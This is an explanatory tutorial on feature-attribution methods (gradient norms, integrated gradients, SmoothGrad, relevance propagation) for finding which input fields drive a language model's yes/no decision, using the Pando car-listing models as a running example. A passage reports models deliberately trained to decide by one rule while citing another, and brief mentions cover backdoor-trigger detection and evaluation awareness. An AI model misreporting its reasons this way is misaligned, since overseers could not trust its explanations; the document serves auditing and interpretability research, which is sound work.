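# Gradient and relevance norms for finding which input fields drive a language model's decision

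## What a field score is and what it is computed from

A field score estimates how much one named part of a language model's input, such as the price in a car listing, affects the model's answer. The computation starts at the answer and works backwards through the network to the input text. This gives a number for each fragment of the text, and the field's score is the sum of the numbers inside that field. Researchers usually call such methods "feature attribution" or "saliency".

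Field scores are easiest to try on a model whose reasons are already known. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 versions of a small language model to follow hidden decision rules. In one of their scenarios, a car purchase, the model receives a one-sentence description of a car and a request for a purchase recommendation, then answers yes or no. Every description has ten fields. Five take one of two values: brand (Toyota or BMW), colour (black or white), drivetrain (front-wheel or all-wheel), interior (leather or cloth) and condition (new or used). The other five are whole numbers: year (2000 to 2025), horsepower (100 to 600), miles per gallon (10 to 60), seats (2 to 9) and price ($5,000 to $100,000).

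Zhong and colleagues trained a decision rule into a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network, using 100,000 examples labeled with the right answer. The rule never appears in the prompt. They kept only models that then got more than 95% of fresh cases right. One of these models follows the rule that if the car is used, the answer is yes. That model says yes to a used white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower, all-wheel drive, 17 miles per gallon, eight seats and a cloth interior, priced at $37,259. The other nine fields did not affect the answer, but an outsider sees only the input sentence and the one-word output.

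For this listing, relevance patching (RelP), a scoring method that alters the rules of the backward pass, gave condition 7.85, price 6.82, year 4.80 and horsepower 3.74, with lower scores down to 0.91 for colour. Condition, the right field, comes first, but price comes a fairly close second even though it plays no part in the rule. These scores are therefore at best evidence for a ranking, and nobody could determine the rule directly from them.

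### From text to a decision margin

A neural network does arithmetic, so the text has to become numbers first. A program splits it into *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words; "BMW" may be a single token, while a price usually takes several. The model then looks up each token's *embedding*, a list of numbers, in a table that covers its whole vocabulary. *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014) describes the table as a matrix with one column per vocabulary word, so a sentence becomes a series of columns in reading order. The paper's table had 29,493 words with 10 numbers each; current language models use thousands of numbers per token. Training sets the embeddings along with the rest of the weights.

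The embedding is the first point at which the input is continuous. For example, there is a vector halfway between the embeddings of "new" and "used", even though no word lies halfway between the two. A method that uses calculus therefore has to start at the embedding, and it describes small movements through a space in which almost every point corresponds to no word.

From the embeddings the network computes its way, layer by layer, to a score for every token that could come next. These raw scores are *logits*. To turn them into probabilities the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, an operation that goes by the name of softmax. For a yes-or-no question only two of the logits matter much, and their difference at the position where the model answers is the *decision margin*:

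Δ = logit("yes") − logit("no")

A positive Δ means the model gives yes a higher probability than no, and e^Δ is the odds of yes to no. The odds are even at Δ = 0 and about 7.4 to 1 at Δ = 2.

The field score uses logits rather than probabilities, which are easier to understand but can rise for one answer merely because the scores of other answers fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early paper on explaining image classifiers, used the raw score of a single class for this reason when generating pictures typical of that class. A yes-or-no decision also depends on the rival answer's score, so the field score uses the margin between the two logits. Anything that raises "yes" and "no" by the same amount, such as a request for a one-word reply, cancels out.

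### Gradients and the backward pass

A derivative is the rate at which one quantity changes as another changes by a very small amount. If we slightly increase the first number in the embedding of the token "used" and leave everything else alone, the margin Δ changes a little, and the change in Δ divided by the change in that number is the derivative of Δ with respect to that number. The list of these derivatives for every number in the embedding is the token's *gradient*. Its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is the *gradient norm*. For example, if an embedding had only two numbers and the gradient were (3, −4), the norm would be 5, so a tiny step in the most effective direction would change the margin by five times the size of the step.

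In practice, a *backward pass* computes all the derivatives at once. Nudging the numbers one at a time would take thousands of runs of the model per token, because each token has thousands of numbers. The network is a long chain of simple operations, and an ordinary forward run stores the intermediate results. The backward pass starts at Δ and works out how Δ depends on the inputs of the last operation. It then uses that result to work out how Δ depends on the inputs of the operation before, and so on back to the embeddings, multiplying the local rates together at each step (the chain rule of school calculus).

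Training uses the same algorithm to adjust the weights, and the pass starts from the loss, a penalty for wrong answers. For an explanation, the weights stay fixed and the pass starts from the prediction, as *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) points out. The starting point affects the scores. With two possible answers and the usual loss, the gradient of the loss lies along the same line as the gradient of the margin (it points the opposite way when "yes" is the right answer and the same way when "no" is). Its norm is the norm of the margin's gradient times the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. This multiplier is the same for every token in a listing, so the order of the tokens doesn't change, but it varies between listings. Where the model gives the right answer a probability of 99%, the loss gradient is a hundredth the size of the margin's, so an average over many listings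 would mostly reflect the ones the model got wrong or was unsure about. In *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (2014), Denil, Demiraj and colleagues did start from the loss, but they gave the network the opposite of its own prediction as the "correct" label. The multiplier is then the probability of the answer the model predicted, which is never below one half.

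With these pieces the plain gradient version of a field score fits on one line. For a field F in a listing x, with e_t for the embedding of token t:

score of F = sum, over the tokens t in F, of ‖∂Δ(x)/∂e_t‖

The sum requires knowing which tokens belong to which field. This is easy in the car listings, because each field occupies its own few words. One of the researchers wrote in a personal recap of *Pando* on the forum LessWrong that this neat alignment is a reason to be cautious about expecting the good results to hold in real audits.

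### Three meanings of importance

People who ask which field was important may want to know any of three things: how much the answer would move under a tiny change to the field (sensitivity), how much of the answer the field accounts for (contribution), or whether the answer would have been different had the field held another value (causal effect). These can come apart in a model simple enough to check by hand. Suppose a formula, with no neural network anywhere, sets

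Δ = 0.5 × (horsepower in hundreds) − 3 × (age in decades)

and the car has 450 horsepower and is one year old. Horsepower adds 2.25 and age takes away 0.3, which leaves Δ = 1.95, a yes. By contribution, horsepower is nearly the whole story. By sensitivity the order reverses, 3 against 0.5. For causal effect one has to name an alternative. Make the car ten years old and Δ falls to −0.75, a no; cut the horsepower to 100 and Δ is still 0.2, a yes. But make the car two years old and nothing happens to the answer either, so even "the causal effect of age" is incomplete until somebody says which other ages are in play.

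Sensitivity also has a weakness, because it depends on units. Measuring age in years instead of decades lowers its sensitivity from 3 to 0.3, below horsepower's, even though the formula gives the same answers. Token embeddings all share one set of coordinates, so the gradient norm avoids the crudest form of this problem.

A gradient norm measures sensitivity, meaning how steeply the margin can change around the input's actual embedding. It has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a field pushed towards yes or no, and the norms don't add up to Δ or any other particular quantity. It also doesn't directly measure the effect of changing "used" to "new", because that change is a jump from one point in the embedding space to another, and the slope at the starting point may not hold all the way across.

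The early literature on text did not clearly distinguish how sensitive a decision is to an input from how much the input contributes to it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) trained networks to judge the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. They scored each dimension of each word's embedding by the absolute value of the derivative of the decision score with respect to that dimension. They describe this value as both the sensitivity of the decision to the dimension and the amount the dimension contributes. The two readings roughly agree on easy sentences. For example, in "I hate the movie", all three of their networks put the high scores on "hate".

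Li and colleagues also tested a harder sentence, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In their simplest network, which processes words one after another, the high scores all fell on the second clause, and the first clause scored close to zero. The network still correctly classified the sentence as very negative, but it confidently classified "though the plot is interesting" alone as positive. Removing the low-scoring clause therefore reversed the verdict, so a clause can have a low score and a large causal effect. They report this as a limitation of their method and suggest that first derivatives may be too rough where the network is highly nonlinear.

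*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) objects that derivative-based saliency assumes the decision score is a linear combination of the inputs. This objection seems right when the derivative is used to measure how much each input contributes to the score. It goes too far when the derivative is used to measure sensitivity, because a derivative is an exact local rate of change for any smooth function, linear or not. Linearity is assumed only when someone reads that rate as a share of the total score or uses it to estimate the effect of a change as large as replacing a word.

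The same backward pass can also give a closer measure of contribution. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas took the derivative with respect to the presence of the word and showed that it equals the dot product of the word's gradient with its embedding, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In a purely linear model, these dot products plus a constant sum exactly to the score. The dot products are also signed, but Denil and colleagues discarded the sign by taking absolute values.

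Measuring a field's causal effect requires changing the input. To set a standard for which fields matter to a model, Zhong and colleagues drew new values for one field 10,000 times while holding the other nine fixed, and counted the field as relevant if the output changed in more than 1% of the draws. A gradient norm measures something else, and its definition does not guarantee that it identifies the same fields, so this has to be tested by experiment.

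### One decision and the model in general

Suppose the rule had been a little longer: yes if the car is used and costs less than $40,000, otherwise no. Price matters for the used BMW at $37,259, because adding $3,000 would change the answer to no. It doesn't matter for a new car, because the answer is no at any price. The model therefore uses price, even though price had no effect on its decision about the new car.

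*Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), a report on a workshop about interpreting language-processing networks, gives two names for explaining a particular decision, "prediction interpretability" and "local introspection", and two for finding what a model has learned in general, "model interpretability" and "global introspection". A backward pass is local because it gives slopes at one input. To describe the model in general, one runs backward passes on several inputs and averages the results. Zhong and colleagues reported each field's mean score over ten listings alongside the individual scores. Such a mean can understate the importance of a field that matters only in rare circumstances, and those circumstances may not occur in ten listings.

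### Why not ask the model

Asking the model why it said yes is more direct than computing field scores. In the *Pando* experiments, when the model gave its true reasons, they worked at least as well as any method that looked inside the network. But an outsider can't tell whether the stated reasons are honest.

Zhong and colleagues began the model's reply about the used BMW with "yes, because" and let it continue, but it added nothing. It had been trained on bare yes-or-no answers. According to the recap of *Pando*, asking such models does sometimes turn up relevant information. Other models in the collection give fluent but wrong explanations, because the researchers trained them to decide by one rule and cite another that shares no field with the first. In one of the paper's examples, a model judges requests by the level of oversight, logging and estimated risk, but explains its decisions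 by the user's authorisation and trust score and the complexity of the request.

Somebody planted those wrong reasons, so they don't show how often ordinary models misreport. For evidence of that, Zhong and colleagues rely on earlier work, mainly a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and others on written reasoning that misrepresents what drove the answer. The case for field scores holds even if misreporting is rare, because it can still happen and readers can't detect it from the text of the explanation.

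### Origins in image recognition

The method was used on images before it was applied to text. Simonyan and colleagues, who credit a 2010 paper by Baehrens and others with a similar technique, took a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and computed the derivative of a class's score with respect to every pixel. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. They argued that near any given photograph a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the derivatives, so a large derivative marks a pixel where a small change moves the score a lot. The resulting "saliency maps" located objects with a 46.4% error rate in a 2013 contest (the winner had 29.9%), although the network had not been trained on labels giving their locations. In 2014 Denil and colleagues applied the idea to film reviews, scoring words and sentences and keeping the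 top sentences as a summary. In a test later that year, a separate classifier that saw only the top-scoring fifth of each review's sentences got 82.8% of the reviews right, against 83.0% with the full text and 73.2% with a random fifth. This shows that the chosen sentences carried the sentiment, but it doesn't quite show that the network relied on them. Applying the method to text also requires choosing how to combine a token's derivatives into one score. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the derivatives for a pixel's three colour values, but a token's embedding has far more values, and there is no obvious reason to use only the largest derivative.

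## Computing a gradient norm for each token

A common way to combine a text token's derivatives into one score is to take the length of its gradient vector. Zhong and colleagues did this in *Pando*, using the gradient of the decision margin Δ. Other researchers differentiate another output, combine the derivatives differently, or average many gradients. Any of these changes can alter which token scores highest.

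### The procedure

For a record with a yes-or-no answer, the steps are:

1. Write the record into the prompt and find the answer position, which is the last token before the model's reply. The car prompts in *Pando* end with "Purchase Recommendation (yes/no):", so the answer position is the last token of that phrase.
2. Run the model forward, read the logits of "yes" and "no" at the answer position, and subtract: Δ = logit("yes") − logit("no").
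3. Hold the weights fixed and run one backward pass from Δ to the token embeddings. This gives each token t its gradient, ∂Δ/∂e_t.
4. Take the length of each gradient: s_t = ‖∂Δ/∂e_t‖₂. (The small 2 marks ordinary length.)

The output is one non-negative number per token. *Pando* shows a sample output with 2.34 for "BMW" and 1.56 for "2020". The words of the question also get scores, but field scores exclude them because they belong to no field.

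Step 2 can fail without warning. In many vocabularies "yes", "Yes" and "yes" with a space in front are three different tokens, and Δ should use the one the model produces. The model may also start its reply with another word, in which case the subtraction still gives a number but compares two words the model was unlikely to write next. Checking that "yes" and "no" together have nearly all of the probability helps detect these errors.

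Step 3 stops at the embeddings because, as Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, point out, the table lookup before them is typically not differentiable. (Captum is an open-source library of explanation methods from Meta.)

The computation is fast. In *Jacobian Scopes*, a study of gradient scores on current language models, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed the backward pass for a short translation prompt at 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. They skipped the gradients of the weights, which are needed for training but not for an explanation.

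### Why the target is a difference of two logits

Starting the backward pass from the "yes" logit alone can rank tokens differently than starting from the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits. Take two tokens with made-up gradients of two numbers each. For "used", the gradient of the "yes" logit is (2, 0) and that of the "no" logit is (−2, 0). For the last word of the question, the gradients are (5, 1) and (5, 0). With "yes" alone, the last word scores 5.1 and "used" scores 2, but with the difference, they score 1 and 4. The ranking reverses because the last word affects both logits almost equally, and the subtraction removes that shared effect.

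The same problem shows up in ordinary text. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, asked why GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". When tokens are scored for their effect on "barking" alone, the highest-scoring token is usually the one just before the prediction, here "from", which explains the "-ing" ending but not the choice of "barking". When they instead used the difference between the model's outputs for "barking" and "crying", the word "dog" raised that difference, and when the alternative was "walking", the word "stop" did.

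To test this more widely, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where grammar determines which word is right. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". They took 12 sets of such pairs and checked whether the scores ranked the deciding word highly in GPT-2 and in GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters. Scores based on a difference did better overall than scores based on one output, which did not always beat random numbers. For most of the methods, this advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. This is relevant to a car listing, where the whole question comes between the fields and the answer.

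Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to make 4,000 guesses about which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient-times-input scores for one word, and 65.6% with the same scores for the difference between the two words. Yin and Neubig report that the improvement from taking the difference is statistically significant, but it is small.

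Taking the gradient of a probability skews an average over listings in much the same way as taking the gradient of the loss. If the probabilities of "yes" and "no" sum to 1, and p is the probability of "yes", the gradient of p is the gradient of Δ multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when the model is 99% sure.

A difference of log-probabilities has no such problem, because log p("yes") − log p("no") is exactly Δ. Much recent work therefore uses the same target, though it names it differently. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), a method for adjusting a model's behaviour while it runs, starts from the log-probability of a preferred response minus that of a rejected one. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) uses the difference between the logits of "Evaluation" and "Deployment" to find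 which words lead a model to classify a prompt as a test.

Some methods still use a single target. Given a target text, Captum uses the log-probability of that text alone. To find hidden trigger words in text classifiers, Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, compute each token's gradient norm for the predicted class's logit and divide it by the average norm in the sentence. This removes any multiplier that all the tokens share. The same division could stop a few listings from dominating an average.

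### The norm and the signed score

Gradient times input, the dot product of a token's gradient with its embedding, can disagree completely with the gradient norm. Let the embedding be e = (2, −1) and the gradient g = (3, 6). Then

norm: √(3² + 6²) = √45 ≈ 6.7

dot product: 3 × 2 + 6 × (−1) = 0

Both numbers are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes to the embedding. The dot product measures the effect of stretching or shrinking it. If the embedding shrinks by 1%, to (1.98, −0.99), the first-order change in Δ is 1% of the dot product, which is zero. The norm measures the effect of a small step in the direction that increases Δ most. For a step δ, the first-order change in Δ is g·δ, which is at most the length of g times the length of δ and reaches that limit when δ points the same way as g. Liu and colleagues justify the norm as a measure of influence because it gives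 the largest change that a tiny step of fixed size can produce.

Replacing the word is a third kind of change. If the new word's embedding is (3, 1), the step is (1, 2) and the first-order estimate of the change in Δ is 3 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 15. The estimate is −15 for a word at (1, −3) and 0 for a word at (4, −2). The norm reflects the worst case over all directions, including many that don't lead to any word, so a token can have a large norm even if no realistic replacement would change the answer. The dot product of zero can also mislead, since two of these three replacements could change the margin a lot.

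Unlike the norm, the dot product preserves the sign of each token's contribution and the total across tokens. If one token in a linear model contributes 4 to the margin and another contributes −4, their dot products sum to zero, which is their combined contribution. Their norms sum to a positive number that doesn't correspond to anything in the output.

The sign of a token's score carries information in practice. Nguyen and colleagues used a method that averages many gradients to compute signed scores for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on questions that invite common misconceptions. Removing the tokens with the most negative scores made the models favour the preferred answer more, and removing the most positive ones had the opposite effect.

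But the dot product depends on where zero lies in the embedding space, and a measure of a token's contribution should not. If we added the same vector to every embedding and had the first layer subtract it again, the model's answers, the gradients and their norms would stay the same, but all the dot products could change.

Names in this literature are unreliable, and it helps to look at the formula. These are four scores in use, computed for the same embedding and gradient:

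| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | √(3² + 6²) | 6.7 |
| L1 norm of the gradient | 3 + 6 | 9 |
| Length of the entry-by-entry product | √(6² + (−6)²) | 8.5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 − 6 | 0 |

Yin and Neubig's "gradient norm" is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. It can rank tokens differently from the L2 norm. For example, a gradient of (5, 0) has a larger L2 norm than (3, 3), 5 versus about 4.2, but a smaller L1 norm, 5 versus 6. Liu and colleagues test a method called "Input × Gradient", but they take the length of the entry-by-entry product, so positive and negative entries cannot cancel.

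In Yin and Neubig's grammar tests, the norm was worse than the signed scores at ranking the deciding word near the top. They left it out of their study with students for this reason and because it has no direction. These results are evidence against the norm, but they come from a different task and two older models, and they used the L1 version.

### Saturation

All four scores rely on the slope at a single point, and a slope can be tiny where an input matters a great deal. Let the margin depend on one input number z through

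Δ = 10·tanh(z)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. At z = 3 the margin is 9.95 and the slope is only about 0.1, because the curve is already nearly flat. Yet moving z from 0 to 3 raised Δ by the full 9.95. Multiplying the slope by the input doesn't help much, since 0.1 × 3 is 0.3.

With a second input w = 0.5, the margin becomes Δ = 10·tanh(z) + w, and its slope with respect to w is 1. A ranking by gradient norm puts w ahead of z by a factor of ten, although w contributes only 0.5 to the margin and z contributes the rest. Researchers call this saturation.

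Nguyen and colleagues give saturation as a reason for not using plain gradients. When a model is confident, the gradient can shrink even for a token that is critical to the decision. Some of this shrinkage comes from differentiating a probability, which flattens out near 1 whatever happens inside the network. Differentiating Δ instead avoids that part of the problem, but it doesn't help with flat regions in the layers below, and the logits alone don't show how common those are.

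### Integrated gradients

One remedy is to collect the slopes along a path instead of taking only the last one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed this in 2017 under the name integrated gradients. The method needs a baseline b, an alternative set of embeddings to compare with. It then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input e and averages the gradient on the way:

IG_t = (e_t − b_t) · ∫₀¹ ∂Δ(b + α(e − b))/∂e_t dα

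Here α is the fraction of the path travelled, and the dot product gives each token one signed number. These numbers add up to Δ(e) − Δ(b) because the gradient multiplied by the direction of travel is the rate at which Δ changes along the path, and adding up that rate gives the total change. In the example above, with a baseline of zero for both inputs, z gets 9.95 and w gets 0.5.

A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, each requiring its own forward and backward pass. Nguyen and colleagues used 5 steps for their language models, Liu and colleagues 20, and Singh and Chaudhary 50. Accuracy depends on where the steps fall as well as how many there are. Liu and colleagues evaluate the gradient at the far end of each interval. For 10·tanh(z) from 0 to 3, the exact answer is 9.95, and that placement gives 6.97 with 5 steps, 9.21 with 20 and 9.65 with 50. Evaluating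 at the middle of each interval gives 9.95 with 5 steps. Users can check their number and placement of steps by adding up the token scores and comparing the sum with Δ(e) − Δ(b).

The baseline is harder to choose. Liu and colleagues and Singh and Chaudhary set all the embeddings to zero, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest either zeros or the embedding of a mask token. A prompt made of zeros is not a text, so it's unclear what it means to compare a car listing with it. Miglani and colleagues, writing about methods that change the input, recommend a baseline that could naturally occur in the same place, such as one city in place of another. The same reasoning applies here. For the listing of the used BMW, the baseline could replace "used" with "new" and keep everything else the same. But then the scores add up to the difference in Δ between the two listings, which two forward runs can measure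 without gradients. Integrated gradients are worth the extra computation only when the baseline changes many fields at once and somebody wants to divide the difference among them.

The path from the baseline to the input is also a problem. Liu and colleagues examined gradients in LLaMA-3.2 1B at several points between a prompt of zeros and a real sentence about a person's politics. Very near the zeros, the gradients were large and almost entirely on the first few tokens. They attributed this to the attention sink, the tendency of these models to concentrate attention on the earliest tokens regardless of content. In the middle of the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest. Only the scores near the end resembled those of the plain gradient, which identified "Columbia" as the reason for predicting "liberal". Averaging over the path gave the early tokens too much weight and hid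 "Columbia". The evidence is a single sentence, with no planted rule to check the scores against, but the mechanism they describe would affect any prompt with a baseline of zeros.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and others introduced for images in 2017, averages gradients around the input instead of along a path. One adds random noise to the embeddings, computes the gradient, repeats this n times and takes the mean:

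SmoothGrad_t = (1/n) Σᵢ ∂Δ(e + noiseᵢ)/∂e_t

Averaging gradients over n noisy copies of the input needs no baseline, but it takes n passes and requires choosing the size of the noise. The order of averaging and taking the norm also matters, because gradients that point in opposite directions cancel when the vectors are averaged but not when their norms are.

The method uses averaging to smooth out image gradients, which often look speckled, with large values scattered over pixels that don't seem to matter. Saturation is a different problem, and averaging helps on a flat stretch only if the noise is large enough to reach the steep part. For Δ = 10·tanh(z) at z = 3, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the average slope from 0.10 to 0.16, and a standard deviation of 1 raises it to 0.49. The average slope between 0 and 3 is 3.3. More noise would bring the average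 closer to that value, but in a language model it would also move the embeddings further from any real text.

### Results on current language models

Liu and colleagues compared several of these scores on six models released in 2024 and 2025. The models predicted the last word of 1,000 story passages from the LAMBADA dataset and of 1,000 English translations from German. For each score, they removed the highest-ranked tokens by setting the tokens' embeddings to zero, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. A larger fall means the model relied more on the removed tokens. The table gives the average fall when they removed between 5% and 20% of the tokens.

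| Model and task | Gradient norm of the correct word's logit | Length of entry-by-entry product | Integrated gradients, 20 steps | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, stories | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, translation | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, stories | 1.16 | 1.12 | 0.69 | 1.17 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, translation | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, stories | 1.68 | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.77 |
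| Qwen2.5 1.5B, translation | 1.24 | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, stories | 1.34 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B, stories | 1.64 | 1.56 | 0.69 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-3 1B, translation | 1.30 | 1.36 | 0.87 | 1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B, stories | 1.78 | 1.70 | 1.50 | 1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | 1.06 | 1.17 | 1.34 | 1.20 |

Removing random tokens gave smaller falls, of 0.18 to 0.42, so every method was better than random selection at finding tokens that affect the decision. Most differences between methods are much smaller than the gap between the methods and random removal.

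Fisher Scope, one of the paper's new methods, also computes the length of a gradient in one backward pass. It starts from the direction in the model's final internal vector along which a small change most alters the whole set of output probabilities, rather than from the logit of one word. It beat the single-logit norm in all twelve rows, by 0.01 to 0.14 (the standard errors are about 0.01). Liu and colleagues find this surprising because the test is about the correct word, which Fisher Scope doesn't use.

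It is less surprising in light of Yin and Neubig's argument, because a push that raises all the logits equally doesn't change the probabilities, and Fisher Scope ignores it. For a yes-or-no question the connection is exact. The model computes each logit as the dot product of its final vector y with a fixed vector for that word, so Δ = (w_yes − w_no)·y. If "yes" has probability p and "no" has the rest, the matrix that measures how the probabilities respond to changes in y (the Fisher information matrix) reduces to

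F = p(1 − p)(w_yes − w_no)(w_yes − w_no)ᵀ

The only direction left in it is w_yes − w_no, so Fisher Scope equals the gradient norm of Δ divided by a constant, and the two rank the tokens identically. The last column of the table is therefore the closest of the four to the score in *Pando*. It supports choosing the margin over a single logit, but only indirectly, because the tests involved open vocabularies.

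The paper's other new method, Temperature Scope, did best on the Qwen models, but it would work poorly for a yes-or-no decision. It measures how much each token affects the length of the final vector, which controls how confident the model is, so a token that turned the vector from yes to no without changing its length would score zero.

The best of the three new methods, which include the single-logit norm, beat the better of the two existing methods by a statistically significant margin in ten of the twelve rows. This comparison slightly favors the new methods, because Liu and colleagues chose the best method in each group using the same passages used for the comparison, and had more new methods to choose from.

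The plain gradient norm did better in six rows, and the entry-by-entry product with the embedding did better in six. The results split mostly by model family. The norm was better in every LLaMA row and the product in every Qwen row, while for Gemma one was better on stories and the other on translation. Liu and colleagues didn't test the signed dot product, so we can't tell from these results whether a sign helps or hurts.

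Integrated gradients did worse than the plain norm in seven rows of this table, sometimes by a lot, but better in five, including all four for Qwen. They were the best method for translation on Gemma-3 4B. These results are more favorable than the paper's conclusion that integrated gradients perform poorly for language models. The comparison also depends on how tokens are removed. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with a padding token instead of zeros, the plain norm and integrated gradients performed about equally on Gemma. For the 1B model on stories, the falls were 0.80 and 0.81, compared with 1.64 and 0.69 when zeros were used. The plain norm still led on LLaMA, and integrated gradients still led slightly on Qwen.

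This is a weak case for using integrated gradients by default, because they take about twenty times as much computing time. For a field score, the same time would cover twenty listings instead of one, and a field that matters only for some cars is more likely to show up among twenty.

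## Replacing the gradient with relevance propagation

Integrated gradients give the tokens contributions that add up to a known total, but computing them takes many backward passes. Relevance propagation aims to produce contributions that add up using only one. It changes how the backward pass treats some of the network's operations, so that the pass divides the value of Δ among the tokens instead of measuring how steeply Δ changes.

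Bach and others introduced the method in 2015 as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), at first for image classifiers. Every number inside the network receives a *relevance*, meaning its share of the output. Each layer passes its whole total back to the layer before it, so nothing gets lost or added on the way:

Δ = total relevance in the last layer = … = total relevance of the input tokens

Most of a network consists of weighted sums, and for these the rule is to divide relevance in proportion to what each input added. Suppose a unit computes z = 4x₁ − x₂ with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, so that z = 8 − 3 = 5, and suppose the unit has relevance 10. Then x₁ receives 8/5 of the 10, which is 16, and x₂ receives −3/5 of it, which is −6. The total is still 10, although one share is larger than the total and the other is negative. For a layer with inputs x_i, weights w_ij and outputs z_j, the rule is

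R_i = Σ_j (x_i·w_ij / z_j)·R_j

One common variant adds a small number to z_j so that the shares don't become very large when z_j is close to zero. Another gives more weight to positive contributions than to negative ones.

The basic rule gives the same answer as gradient times input. If the relevance of each output is its gradient g_j times its value z_j, the z_j cancels and leaves R_i = x_i·Σ_j w_ij·g_j, which is the input times its own gradient. The ordinary backward pass therefore already handles weighted sums correctly, and the errors in the total come from elsewhere in the network.

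### Four operations that break the total

Current language models are transformers. Each layer has an attention step, which lets a position in the text take in information from other positions, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. Both steps include operations other than weighted sums with fixed weights.

The first case is normalisation. A transformer repeatedly divides a vector by a measure of the vector's own size, to keep the numbers in a workable range. Doubling every entry of the vector therefore leaves the result unchanged. The sum of gradient times input over the entries measures the effect of scaling the vector, so it is zero for any function of the normalised vector. For example, dividing (3, 4) by its length of 5 gives (0.6, 0.8). The derivatives of the first output, 0.6, are 0.128 and −0.096. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 0.384 and −0.384, which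 sum to zero instead of 0.6. A transformer normalises its last vector just before computing the logits, so at that point the shares sum to zero (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero) whether Δ is 0.1 or 10.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) call this "relevance collapse". Ali and others (2022) proposed fixing it by treating the divisor as a constant during the backward pass. With the divisor held at 5, the derivatives are 0.2 and 0, and the shares are 0.6 and 0, which add up to the correct total.

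Gradient times input has the opposite problem with products, where it counts the output twice. For y = a·b with a = 2 and b = 3, the derivatives with respect to a and b are 3 and 2, so each factor gets 6, for a total of 12, although the output is 6. The half rule gives each factor half the credit, so a and b receive 3 each. Many recent models, including Qwen2 and Gemma 2, multiply two intermediate results in the feed-forward step, with one acting as a gate on the other. GPT-2 and Pythia don't have this gate.

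Feed-forward steps also pass numbers through a curved activation function g, such as SiLU, which multiplies z by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with z. At z = 2, SiLU outputs 1.76, but gradient times input, which is the slope times z, gives 2.18. At its minimum, near z = −1.28, SiLU outputs −0.28 but has zero slope, so gradient times input gives no credit. The identity rule replaces the slope with g(z)/z, so multiplying by z gives the full output, g(z).

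This also fixes the saturation example, Δ = 10·tanh(z) + w at z = 3 and w = 0.5, where the gradient ranked w first. The ratio for z is 9.95/3, or about 3.3. The shares become 9.95 for z and 0.5 for w. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave the same shares, but this method needs only one backward pass.

In attention, the output at a position is a weighted average of vectors from the positions it attends to. The weights also depend on the input, so every term is a product of two input-dependent factors and the double counting returns. The simplest fix is to treat the attention weights as constants and assign all the relevance to the vectors being averaged. This preserves the total, but it ignores the input's effect on the weights. Suppose the word "used" affects the output only by making the model attend to the price. This method gives "used" no relevance, although changing it to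 "new" might change the answer.

The ordinary gradient replaces a curve with its tangent, which matches the curve's slope at the current point. All four repairs instead use the straight line through zero and the current point, which accounts for the whole output. With every rule in place, the network becomes a linear stand-in that gives the same Δ for this one listing, and a token's relevance is its contribution to Δ in the stand-in.

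Because these lines pass through zero, relevance depends on where zero lies in the embedding space, a weakness it shares with gradient times input.

### AttnLRP and RelP

Researchers disagree mainly about how to treat attention. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and others proposed in 2024, propagates relevance through the attention weights instead of holding them constant. It applies the half rule to the product of weights and vectors, so half of the relevance goes to the weights. That half then passes back through the softmax to the raw attention scores, and from there to the vectors used to compute them.

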